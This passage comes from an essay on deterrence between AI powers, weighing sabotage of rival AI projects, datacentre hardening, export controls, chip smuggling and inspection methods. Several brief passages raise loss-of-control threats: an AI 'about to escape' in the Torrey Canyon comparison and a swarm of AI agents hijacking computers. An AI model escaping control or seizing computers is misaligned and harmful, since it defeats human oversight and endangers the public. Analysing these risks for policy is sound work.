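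Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. By 1 March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war again.

None of the targets in these cases could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Iraq was already fighting Iran and didn't retaliate. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, but it warned the Americans and nobody at the base died. An attack on an American or Chinese datacentre would risk nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran, but that campaign shows only what a superpower will do to a much weaker state.

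The Chinese case is the most useful comparison. In 1964, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, yet President Johnson decided that an attack wasn't worth it. In 1969, after fighting on their border, the Soviet Union also considered striking China's nuclear sites. By then China had a small arsenal, and the Soviets held back. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that great powers rarely risk such attacks.

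Waiting may not always work, however. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it could still deter China from using it. If superintelligence could break deterrence, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, its owner's rivals wouldn't have that protection. The history is therefore less reassuring about a technology that could make everyone else's weapons useless than about one that gives its owner another powerful weapon.

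### Self-defence or aggression

Whether a maiming attack is self-defence has practical as well as legal consequences, because a government that thinks it is the victim of aggression is more likely to retaliate.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticise the threat to sabotage rival AI projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, and that rivals threaten its project to preserve some balance of power. They think pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

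International law offers limited support for such attacks. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments think this right also covers an attack that is about to happen. Mueller notes that preemptive war may therefore be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. MAIM's supporters have used both words. Hendrycks and colleagues originally wrote of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would "preemptively sabotage" projects they saw as imminent threats.

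Attacking a state because it is about to finish a superintelligence is more accurately called preventive than preemptive, since being about to have a dangerous capability isn't the same as being about to attack. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

Still, the usual test of imminence fits this case badly. If a finished superintelligence could disable rivals' defences at once, a state that waited for signs of an attack would act too late. Some governments already accept a looser test. In 2017 Britain's attorney general said that one factor in judging whether a threat is imminent is whether there will be another chance to act effectively. A state facing unstoppable recursive self-improvement by a rival's AI could argue that there won't be. But Israel could have made a similar argument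 about a reactor that would have been dangerous to bomb once it was running.

The danger of losing control of an AI provides a different justification for attack, since it doesn't depend on anyone's hostile intentions. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and the Royal Air Force bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Few people objected. An AI that was about to escape might threaten other countries in a similar way. But the *Torrey Canyon* was abandoned and visibly leaking, whereas an AI developer would insist, perhaps correctly, that its project was safe.

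Under MAIM, each state also decides for itself whether its actions count as self-defence. Suppose China sabotages an American recursion and calls this self-defence. The United States denies that it wanted dominance, calls the sabotage an armed attack, and damages Chinese datacentres, also claiming self-defence. Both governments could sincerely believe their own claims. China's claim would be even weaker if it was attempting a recursion of its own.

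Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments come to understand superintelligence. That may happen, but deterrence works only if both sides agree on the rules before a crisis. If only the attacker has accepted the new norm, the victim will respond according to the old one.

### Sprinting, hiding and striking first

A state that expects sabotage doesn't have to give up its project. It could try to finish before anyone can stop it.

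Suppose a project takes twelve months if done carefully and six months if rushed. Once finished, a careful project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a rushed one has a 30 percent chance. If nobody threatens the project, its owner has good reason to be careful, because care raises the chance of a safe success from 70 to 90 percent.

Now suppose rivals have a 10 percent chance of wrecking the project each month. A careful project has only a 28 percent chance of lasting twelve months, while a rushed one has a 53 percent chance of lasting six. After allowing for disasters, the chance of a safe success is 25 percent for the careful project and 37 percent for the rushed one, so the owner now does better by rushing.

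The threat has also raised the chance of a disaster from 10 percent with the careful project to 16 percent with the rushed one, even though sabotage stops nearly half of rushed projects.

Rivals could avoid this by threatening rushed projects more than careful ones. If they had a 20 percent chance each month of wrecking a rushed project, but still only 10 percent for a careful one, rushing would offer just an 18 percent chance of a safe success. The owner would return to being careful, and the overall chance of disaster would fall to about 3 percent. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to reserve the most severe threats for the riskiest methods. This approach works only if rivals can tell when a project has started to rush, and can respond within six months.

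The owner might also try to hide or protect its project, as Iraq did after Osirak and Iran did at Fordow. But this can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear sites would be too well protected for Israel to destroy. He argued for acting soon on the grounds that Israel would shortly lose the ability to act.

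The commitment problem arises again here, this time because a state may lose its ability to sabotage a rival. A state that sees its rival building a datacentre underground has to decide whether to attack before the site is protected. The rival could promise to stay open to inspection afterwards, but it would have much less reason to keep that promise once the datacentre was safe from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models.

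Experts therefore give conflicting advice about protection. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened datacentres, because an attack that probably won't work is less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Both could be right, because protection may discourage an attack once it is in place, but news that it is coming may prompt a rival to attack sooner. Mueller points out that a country can't make its AI as safe as possible from attack and also leave it exposed to reassure its rivals.

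The owner's remaining option is to attack the saboteur first. Mueller points out that a state can defend its AI by destroying the weapons that threaten it, although between the United States and China this could start a major war. Such an attack would be preemptive if the owner thought sabotage was imminent.

Schelling described how this fear can reinforce itself. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

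Cyberweapons could make this problem particularly bad. Suppose China has hidden software in American datacentres, and the two countries come close to war over Taiwan. American engineers start searching their systems. China would lose its means of sabotage if they found the software, so it has a reason to use the software before they do. The Americans can foresee this, so they have a reason to disable China's hackers first, even if neither government wanted an attack when the crisis began.

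Nuclear powers escaped a similar pressure to strike early by putting missiles on submarines, which could survive a first strike. A saboteur would want an equivalent, such as several independent ways into a rival's systems. But it can't show its rival that those ways exist without helping the rival close them.

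## Deterrence through resilience, retaliation and control of chips

MAIM relies on AI projects staying exposed to attack. Several strategists would rather protect the projects so that no rival could gain by attacking. The American government has tried to hold China back by withholding chips. These alternatives don't require threatening to sabotage anyone's research, but most of them do much less to slow the race.

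### Making an attack pointless

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Mazarr applies the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He wants to deter the maiming attack itself.

Mazarr would begin by having each country formally promise not to attack the other's AI industry. The two might also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. He admits that promises won't achieve much by themselves when the two governments trust each other so little. In Root's simplest game, where sabotage is each country's best move whatever the other does, a promise wouldn't change either country's choice.

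The rest of the plan is meant to make sabotage less attractive. The United States would gather better intelligence, partly to identify who had attacked it. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind or had reason to take desperate measures. Above all, it would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and preserve many ways of retaliating, so that an attacker would expect to achieve little and suffer for it.

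This could well make war less likely, but it wouldn't slow the race, because two countries determined not to fall behind will both keep racing. Mazarr accepts that because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) give similar advice in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, but they are less sure how the race will go. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. On RAND's podcast, Mueller compares it to shooting the rapids, where much of the task is to survive and the government has only limited control over the boat's speed.

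In nuclear strategy, "rideout" meant being resilient enough that a government under attack didn't have to respond at once. Frelinger and Mueller hope that sturdier AI infrastructure would give leaders time in a crisis, as survivable nuclear arsenals did by the late 1960s.

They would also develop defences against a rival's new AI weapons as these appear. Rideout is therefore meant to deter ordinary aggression by a country with better AI, as well as attacks on datacentres. An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that AI which improves itself could produce threats faster than anyone could counter them. This is a serious problem because self-improvement might turn a rival's six-month lead, which a country can ride out, into the equivalent of a five-year lead.

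Defences of this kind could slow the race indirectly, by making victory less valuable. In the RAND model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the winner got 100 and the loser got 20, and each country did better by accelerating. If better defences meant the loser could expect more than 60, a country would no longer gain by accelerating against a careful rival, and the game would become a stag hunt. A country would still race if it was sure its rival was racing, but it could stop if it trusted its rival. The defences that matter here protect power grids, banks and nuclear command systems, because a superintelligent enemy would attack these.

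### Promising to hit back

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. It would also harden those projects and hide how advanced they were, so that China couldn't judge where or when to strike.

Retaliation and hardening reinforce each other. Under the earlier rule, a state should attack when the danger from a project, multiplied by the chance that the attack works, exceeds the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. Suppose sabotage has a 50 percent chance of working against an exposed project and a 10 percent chance against a hardened one, and that a promise of retaliation raises the risk of the attack starting a nuclear war from 1 percent to 10 percent. The table shows how dangerous China would have to consider the project before attacking it.

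| | No promise of retaliation | Promise of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed project** | 2% | 20% |
| **Hardened project** | 10% | 100% |

An attack would never be worth the risk if both measures were in place, but a rival that put the danger at 30 percent would still attack if there were only one. The promise therefore works best on rivals that are only mildly worried, which are the least likely to attack anyway.

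The threat to retaliate may also be hard to believe. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration threatened massive retaliation against communist aggression, and critics asked whether it would start a nuclear war over a small conflict in Asia. Chinese leaders might ask the same about a sabotaged training run. A threat to retaliate by wrecking a Chinese datacentre would be more credible, but it would hurt less, since the country that is behind has less to lose.

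Retaliation also requires identifying the attacker, which players were slow to do in the Societal Warfare games that Predd and colleagues describe. Hardening doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is.

If the promise worked, it would protect a reckless project just as well as a careful one, so it would tend to speed up the race. Wildeford and Delaney note that the promise keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. That is an advantage in Washington, but the prospect of such a victory would give China a reason to attack. They call the option risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

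### How export controls work

Export controls can hinder a rival's AI project without attacking it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to export these.

The bureau has to define "powerful", and manufacturers design chips that fall outside the definition. The 2022 rules covered chips that exchanged data with each other quickly, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later the bureau replaced that test with one based on a chip's computing power relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips through them.

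In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed part of this system when the bureau began to judge some sales to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under one condition, set out in the Federal Register, a company may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sells for use in the United States. Officials have approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Many may never arrive, because Chinese regulators have blocked H200 imports to protect China's own chipmakers, according to Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy*. The regulators have made exceptions for a few of the largest Chinese companies.

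The November rule covers the renting of chips. Earlier rules restricted where a chip could be sent but did not clearly restrict who could use it, so a chip could be legally located in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen used it remotely. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the datacentre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a datacentre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or in about 20 other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score in these units is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals about 750 H100s.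 Meta used about 16,000 H100s, more than 20 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3 model.

As written, the rule is hard to avoid. It adds up the computing power of linked datacentres, so a customer can't escape it by spreading work over several sites. It also covers companies that train models for Chinese firms, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed can fall under the rule if their owner finds new customers. Datacentres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

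The two policies of 2026 are somewhat inconsistent. The US government is willing to let Chinese companies buy hundreds of thousands of H200s, but a supplier needs special permission to rent them more than 750.

### How many chips get through

Smugglers have been supplying China with the chips it can't buy. The US Justice Department has brought about six cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, and in August Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips.

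The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say that people linked to the company sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Bangkok firm that was supposedly building datacentres in Thailand. According to GZERO Media, they illegally sent $510 million worth of the servers on to China. To fool inspectors, they allegedly used a hairdryer to peel the labels off real servers and stuck the labels on dummies.

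Officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok firm had nowhere to put so many servers. The servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of datacentre space, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI datacentres in operation. Nvidia replies that a start-up's plans for growth are not a warning sign.

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, reports that American officials now think the total is more than 115,000. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the American nonprofit C4ADS identified three main routes: purchases by Chinese universities and research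 institutes, shipments through other Asian countries, and shell companies, the largest category. C4ADS tracked 56 chips worth $1.7 million going to universities and institutes in the seven months to January 2026. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so the real trade could be far larger.

Even the high estimates of smuggling don't show that the controls have failed. If a third of China's computing power is smuggled, smuggled chips are still a minority, and they cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. The controls have made China's AI more expensive and presumably slower to develop, though no one knows by how much.

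### Whether export controls slow the race

Export controls slow the country that is behind, but a race to superintelligence ends when the leader finishes. Suppose the United States needs 18 months to build superintelligence and China needs 24. Controls that delay China by a year would extend the American lead from 6 months to 18. The United States could spend the extra year on testing, which would delay superintelligence by a year and probably make it safer. Otherwise, superintelligence would still arrive in 18 months.

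Amodei's case for the controls depends on the Americans using that time, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. So far they haven't used it. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and the leading companies are still competing with each other, which a longer lead over China doesn't change.

The controls also give China reasons to race harder. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is well ahead has reason to pause at a level of danger where the state behind it still prefers to race. Being cut off can also frighten a government into war, as the American oil embargo did to Japan in 1941. Losing access to chips is less threatening than losing oil, because China makes its own chips and can smuggle in more. Leaky controls may therefore be less likely than perfect ones to cause a war, although they also hold China back less.

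Taiwan makes restricting China's access to chips more dangerous. Nvidia has most of its chips made there, and a war would probably stop production. The fewer of those chips China can get, the less it would lose if production stopped.

It is uncertain whether the controls will keep working. Before his resignation and return, Huang argued that they were helping Chinese competitors grow, and China's government also says that they have strengthened its industry. Both had something to gain from saying so, but Beijing's decision to turn away H200s is evidence that it is willing to accept worse chips now to be independent later. For now, Chinese chips are slower and use more power, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

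The chip controls are a form of simple denial. They make advanced AI harder for China to develop, whether or not it changes its mind about developing it. Strictly speaking, this isn't deterrence, which requires a threat that the other side can avoid by behaving differently. China can't get the best chips by developing AI more carefully, and it faces the same restrictions whether it is planning an intelligence recursion or a better translation app.

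### The buried datacentre

Suppose the United States moves its most advanced AI project from one enormous site to ten smaller ones, several of them inside mountains.

Mazarr would welcome this because China could no longer stop the project with a surprise attack, so it would have no reason to launch one, and American leaders could stay calm in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller would add that both governments had gained time to think. Someone who wanted to rely on massive retaliation would also approve and would try to keep the locations secret.

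A supporter of MAIM would expect disaster, because the threat of sabotage kept the United States from bidding for dominance, and the mountains now protect it from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would expect China to object long before the work was finished.

Both sides appeal to the Cold War, but to different parts of it. Mazarr compares the datacentre to a hardened missile silo, which makes a first strike pointless, while Hendrycks and Khoja see it as closer to a factory for missile defences.

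Who is right depends on what the datacentre can produce. If superintelligence arrives gradually and never lets its owner disarm a nuclear power, burying the project protects it from attack without threatening anyone. But if superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage within months, rivals lose their last chance to stop the project once it is buried. Each policy is dangerous if the forecast behind the other is correct, and the two governments may disagree about which forecast that is.

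The figures in the table above show how burying a project could backfire. Suppose the United States has promised to retaliate, so that China would attack an exposed project only if it estimated the danger at more than 20 percent, and would never attack a buried one. China estimates the danger at 15 percent and does nothing until its satellites photograph tunnels under construction. Chinese analysts doubt that a peaceful project would need to be underground, and raise their estimate to 25 percent. China now has a reason to attack before the tunnels are finished. *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the same objection to Rideout, that Beijing could interpret defensive measures as preparation for a breakout.

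Resilience conflicts with MAIM less than it seems to, because a country can protect what a rival's AI might attack, such as its hospitals, power stations and nuclear forces, without protecting its own AI projects. A supporter of MAIM could accept this, since it would make a rival's superintelligence less frightening but leave everyone's datacentres exposed. This kind of protection is probably the best part of Mazarr's plan.

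Compromise over the projects themselves is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want American companies to guard their models against thieves, including terrorists, but the same security also keeps out saboteurs.

Chessen (2026) argues in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a RAND presentation, that seven common strategies, including deterrence, each depend on unsettled assumptions. He advises the United States not to commit too early or too late. That is sensible, but even a government that wants to keep its options open has to decide where to build its next datacentre, and construction takes years and is visible to rivals.

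### Accidents caused by haste

If the main danger of an AI race is that developers rush and lose control of what they build, it isn't clear how resilience helps. Putting a project inside a mountain protects it whether or not its developers are careful.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Perry World House and RAND volume in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did so first. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted a few days or weeks. Brundage thought the shorter times partly reflected better testing methods, but the companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. Neither Resilient Equilibrium nor Rideout would give them a reason to take longer before a release.

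*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) defends resilience by drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts are closely linked. Jackson argues that if AI accidents are going to happen anyway, a country should prepare to absorb them. He adds that this preparation is a competitive advantage, because long-run success depends on the benefit left after subtracting the damage.

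Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 a year to any country that has it. The winner loses 50 of that every year to accidents, while a better-prepared rival gets the technology two years later and loses only 20. After five years the winner has gained 250 and the rival 240. After six, the rival leads 320 to 300. A government that believed this would worry less about coming second, and might let its companies take more time.

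This is a good answer for accidents that a country can recover from, which are Jackson's main concern, but not for a loss of control that nobody recovers from. Resilience might still stop some accidents from becoming that bad. For example, the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears would need to hijack a great many computers, and fewer would be vulnerable if governments and companies had secured their networks.

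Protection may also encourage haste. A developer that expects the rest of society to contain its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, much as a bank that expects a bailout will make riskier loans.

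## How much cooperation deterrence itself needs

Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A state can spy on a rival and prepare to sabotage its projects without the rival's agreement, but a stable standoff also depends on what the rival does. The most dangerous version of MAIM may therefore be the only one that needs no global cooperation.

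### What a state can do alone

A stable standoff would have to meet at least five conditions, and a state acting alone can only partly bring about each one.

| Condition | What a state can do alone | What tacit restraint adds | What agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known red lines** | Announce its own | Each side stays below the other's line | A shared definition of a recursion |
| **Visible projects** | Use satellites and spies | Each side leaves its largest sites in view | Inspections |
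| **Assurance that restraint is safe** | Hold back first | Each holds back while the other does | Limits that both sides can check |
| **Limits on hardening** | Leave its own datacentres exposed | Neither side buries its projects | Rules on how much protection is acceptable |
| **Control of crises** | Check its own alarms before acting | Neither side exploits the other's accidents | A channel that both sides answer |

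Two states can easily announce red lines, but they may draw them in different places. Suppose the United States objects only to fully autonomous AI research, while China objects to any laboratory where AI leads at least a quarter of the work. Anthropic, where Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, would already be over the Chinese line but not close to the American one. The two governments would need to talk to discover this difference, though they wouldn't need a treaty.

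Assurance is harder to provide alone, because a state that holds back first may lose the race. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House and RAND volume that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Quarterly chip shipments that Washington could stop if China broke a limit would be more credible than a promise to share superintelligence later. But the chips would also strengthen Chinese AI, making China harder to deter.

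Hardening is similar. If the United States left its datacentres exposed while China buried its own, only China could still sabotage its rival. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate sites and belongs mostly to private companies. The government might have to forbid these companies from protecting their own property.

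In a crisis, a state can check its own intelligence carefully, but it can talk to a rival only if the rival agrees. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The ability to sabotage is the only part of deterrence that a state can secure by itself. States could achieve much of the rest through tacit restraint, but that restraint breaks down easily when nobody has said what would violate it.

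### What treaties added to nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction began without a treaty. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's own people was moral and attacking others was not.

Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Even if all 100 interceptors had hit their targets, they would have made little difference to an attack by thousands of warheads. The treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on hardening, because two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable to each other.

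The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden weapons from them. A joint commission discussed complaints. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

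The two sides took longer to agree to be watched. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev dismissed this "Open Skies" plan as spying, so the Americans secretly sent U-2 spy planes, until the Soviets shot one down in 1960 and a summit in Paris collapsed. Satellites then took over much of the surveillance, and both sides gradually came to tolerate them. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Any member could get the pictures, including countries without spy satellites.

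Much of this has since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies a year later. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Nuclear deterrence has survived so far, which suggests that it never rested mainly on treaties. Mueller attributes mutual vulnerability far more to the physics of missile defence than to any American wish to remain vulnerable. The treaties mostly made the standoff calmer and cheaper. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia developed expensive new weapons to get past American defences.

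Physical limits do less to keep AI rivals vulnerable to attack than they did for nuclear rivals, because a rich government could pay to bury or disperse its datacentres. MAIM therefore probably depends more than mutual assured destruction did on rivals agreeing to stay vulnerable.

### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of a maiming attack would give a state the leverage to demand inspections, so it wouldn't have to depend on spies alone. Abecassis, in his MIRI essay, calls this circular, because a threat can't work unless the state making it can see whether its rival has crossed the red line, and under this plan the state can see that only after its threat has worked.

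Abecassis sees a possible solution in threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival opens its laboratories. He thinks this would be unprecedented. States have good reason to resist such blackmail, and anything they revealed under pressure would need very careful checking.

Iraq is probably the nearest comparison. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days because it had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and didn't return until late 2002, when Iraq readmitted them under threat of invasion. They found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, but the United States invaded anyway. Threats can get inspectors in, but a state that expects to be attacked whatever the inspectors find has little reason to cooperate.

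A state could also make a rival's refusal of an inspection its red line. A refusal is easy to see, so the state could enforce this line without knowing what is inside the laboratory. But a refusal is weaker evidence of a dangerous project if states without one would also refuse.

Suppose again that 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that 45 of those would refuse an inspection. If 30 percent of the 950 harmless projects also refused, to protect their trade secrets, the chance that a refusal came from a real bid would be

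45 / (45 + 285) ≈ 14%

Now suppose inspectors could do their work without learning any secrets, and only 2 percent of harmless projects refused. The chance would be

45 / (45 + 19) ≈ 70%

In the earlier example, a missile strike made sense only when the chance that a project was dangerous was above 40 percent. If harmless projects also refuse inspection, a refusal may not raise the estimate that high, so a threat to punish refusal is believable only once harmless projects have little reason to refuse. This becomes circular if those projects accept inspection only when the threat is believable. Engineers could do as much as generals to break the circle by designing inspections that harmless projects have less reason to refuse, but the two governments would still have to agree on what an inspection involves.

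Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start without full transparency. They expect governments to begin with espionage and agree on verification later, because seeing into each other's projects is better for both sides than an all-out race. They call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation, and argue that states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason. This seems plausible, since rivals can already see enough to make some threats. But fear of sabotage could just as easily lead a government to hide its projects, as Iraq did after Osirak.

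### How to check chips and datacentres

Verification has to establish where the chips are and what they are doing. Location is much the easier of the two.

A trusted server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply, because a signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and gets the chip's reply 5 milliseconds later, at most 500 kilometres of cable lie between them. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip also needs a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. In 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location in this way.

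This would help catch smugglers, but it can't show who is renting a chip or what they are using it for. It also does nothing about chips already smuggled into China.

Inspectors could learn what chips are doing by measuring a datacentre's electricity use and the data passing between its machines. Thousands of chips training one large model exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the groups couldn't easily train one model together. These methods suit a limit on large training runs but are less useful against a recursion, which can look much like ordinary office work.

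A more thorough method is to make the developer keep a record of all its computing and to repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on a trusted machine. Suppose a developer disguises forbidden work that makes up 1 percent of the record. If inspectors repeat 300 pieces, and can recognise a false entry when they see one, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors can check a very small sample and still probably catch the developer. But the record has to cover every chip, and sampling would not reveal a datacentre that the inspectors don't know about.

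Hendrycks and Khoja also mention AI-assisted inspections. An AI inspector could read a company's secret code, report only whether the company had followed the rules, and then be erased. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

These methods are at different stages in 2026. Governments already use satellite photographs and purchase records. Location checks exist but are voluntary. People could already inspect a datacentre if its owner let them in, and METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's data show that a company will sometimes admit outsiders. Chips that can prove what they have computed without leaking secrets are still mostly a research project. *Against racing to AGI* describes the central problem as revealing whether a state has complied while revealing as little else as possible. METR and Anthropic are both American, so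 their arrangement doesn't solve that problem for the United States and China.

### Arms control in a "dead zone"

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments could ever accept inspections of AI models. In their essay for the Perry World House and RAND volume, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same and are present throughout the economy. While an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces, inspecting a leading AI model may reveal both how a company makes its money and how an army plans its operations, and governments would rather compete than reveal so much.

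Vaynman and Volpe would therefore regulate the difference between military and civilian systems instead of AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later put the missiles in remote underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Military AI could similarly run on special hardware or carry a digital watermark.

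An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and keep advanced military AI from countries that rejected them. Companies might join for fear of losing business. Vaynman and Volpe recall that the American chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if it was shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The cartel would do little about the projects that worry supporters of MAIM, because a recursion would probably start in a commercial laboratory, where nobody would label it military. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that states will cheat if a secret advantage could last long or become very large, and they assume that AGI won't give its first owner a massive advantage. Supporters of MAIM assume the opposite. Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning therefore implies that states would cheat on the cartel if superintelligence is decisive, and states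 have less need of MAIM if it isn't.

Their warning about secrets still applies to MAIM. A harmless company might refuse an inspection to protect its secrets, which is why the better kind of inspection matters so much.

### Combining threats with cooperation

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that deterrence and cooperation could help each other. Deterrence would give researchers more time to make AI safe, and cooperation would help them use that time better. Rivals could share safety techniques, ways to prevent misuse and verification methods without first agreeing to limit what they build.

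Suppose researchers working separately have a 10 percent chance each year of learning how to control superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance if countries cooperate. Suppose also that deterrence gives them four years instead of two.

| | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| **Working separately** | 19% | 34% |
| **Cooperating** | 36% | 59% |

Deterrence alone adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success and cooperation alone adds 17, but the two together add 40, so each adds more when the other is present.

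But threats may also destroy the cooperation. If sabotage made the two countries so hostile that their scientists stopped talking, the chance after four years would be 34 percent, slightly worse than after two years of cooperation without threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this danger, and are confident that governments should cooperate but unsure whether they should also adopt deterrence.

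They think limited, agreed verification is unlikely to increase the risk of war. But they say enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small violations, and they find few concrete proposals for it beyond severe economic sanctions. A strong response to a small violation might also start a crisis.

### Whether a treaty could hold without a threat

A treaty, which critics of MAIM often prefer, works only if its members have some reason to obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspectors or fixed penalties. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

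The penalty doesn't have to be military. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. In arms control, the usual penalty is that the other side leaves the treaty. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

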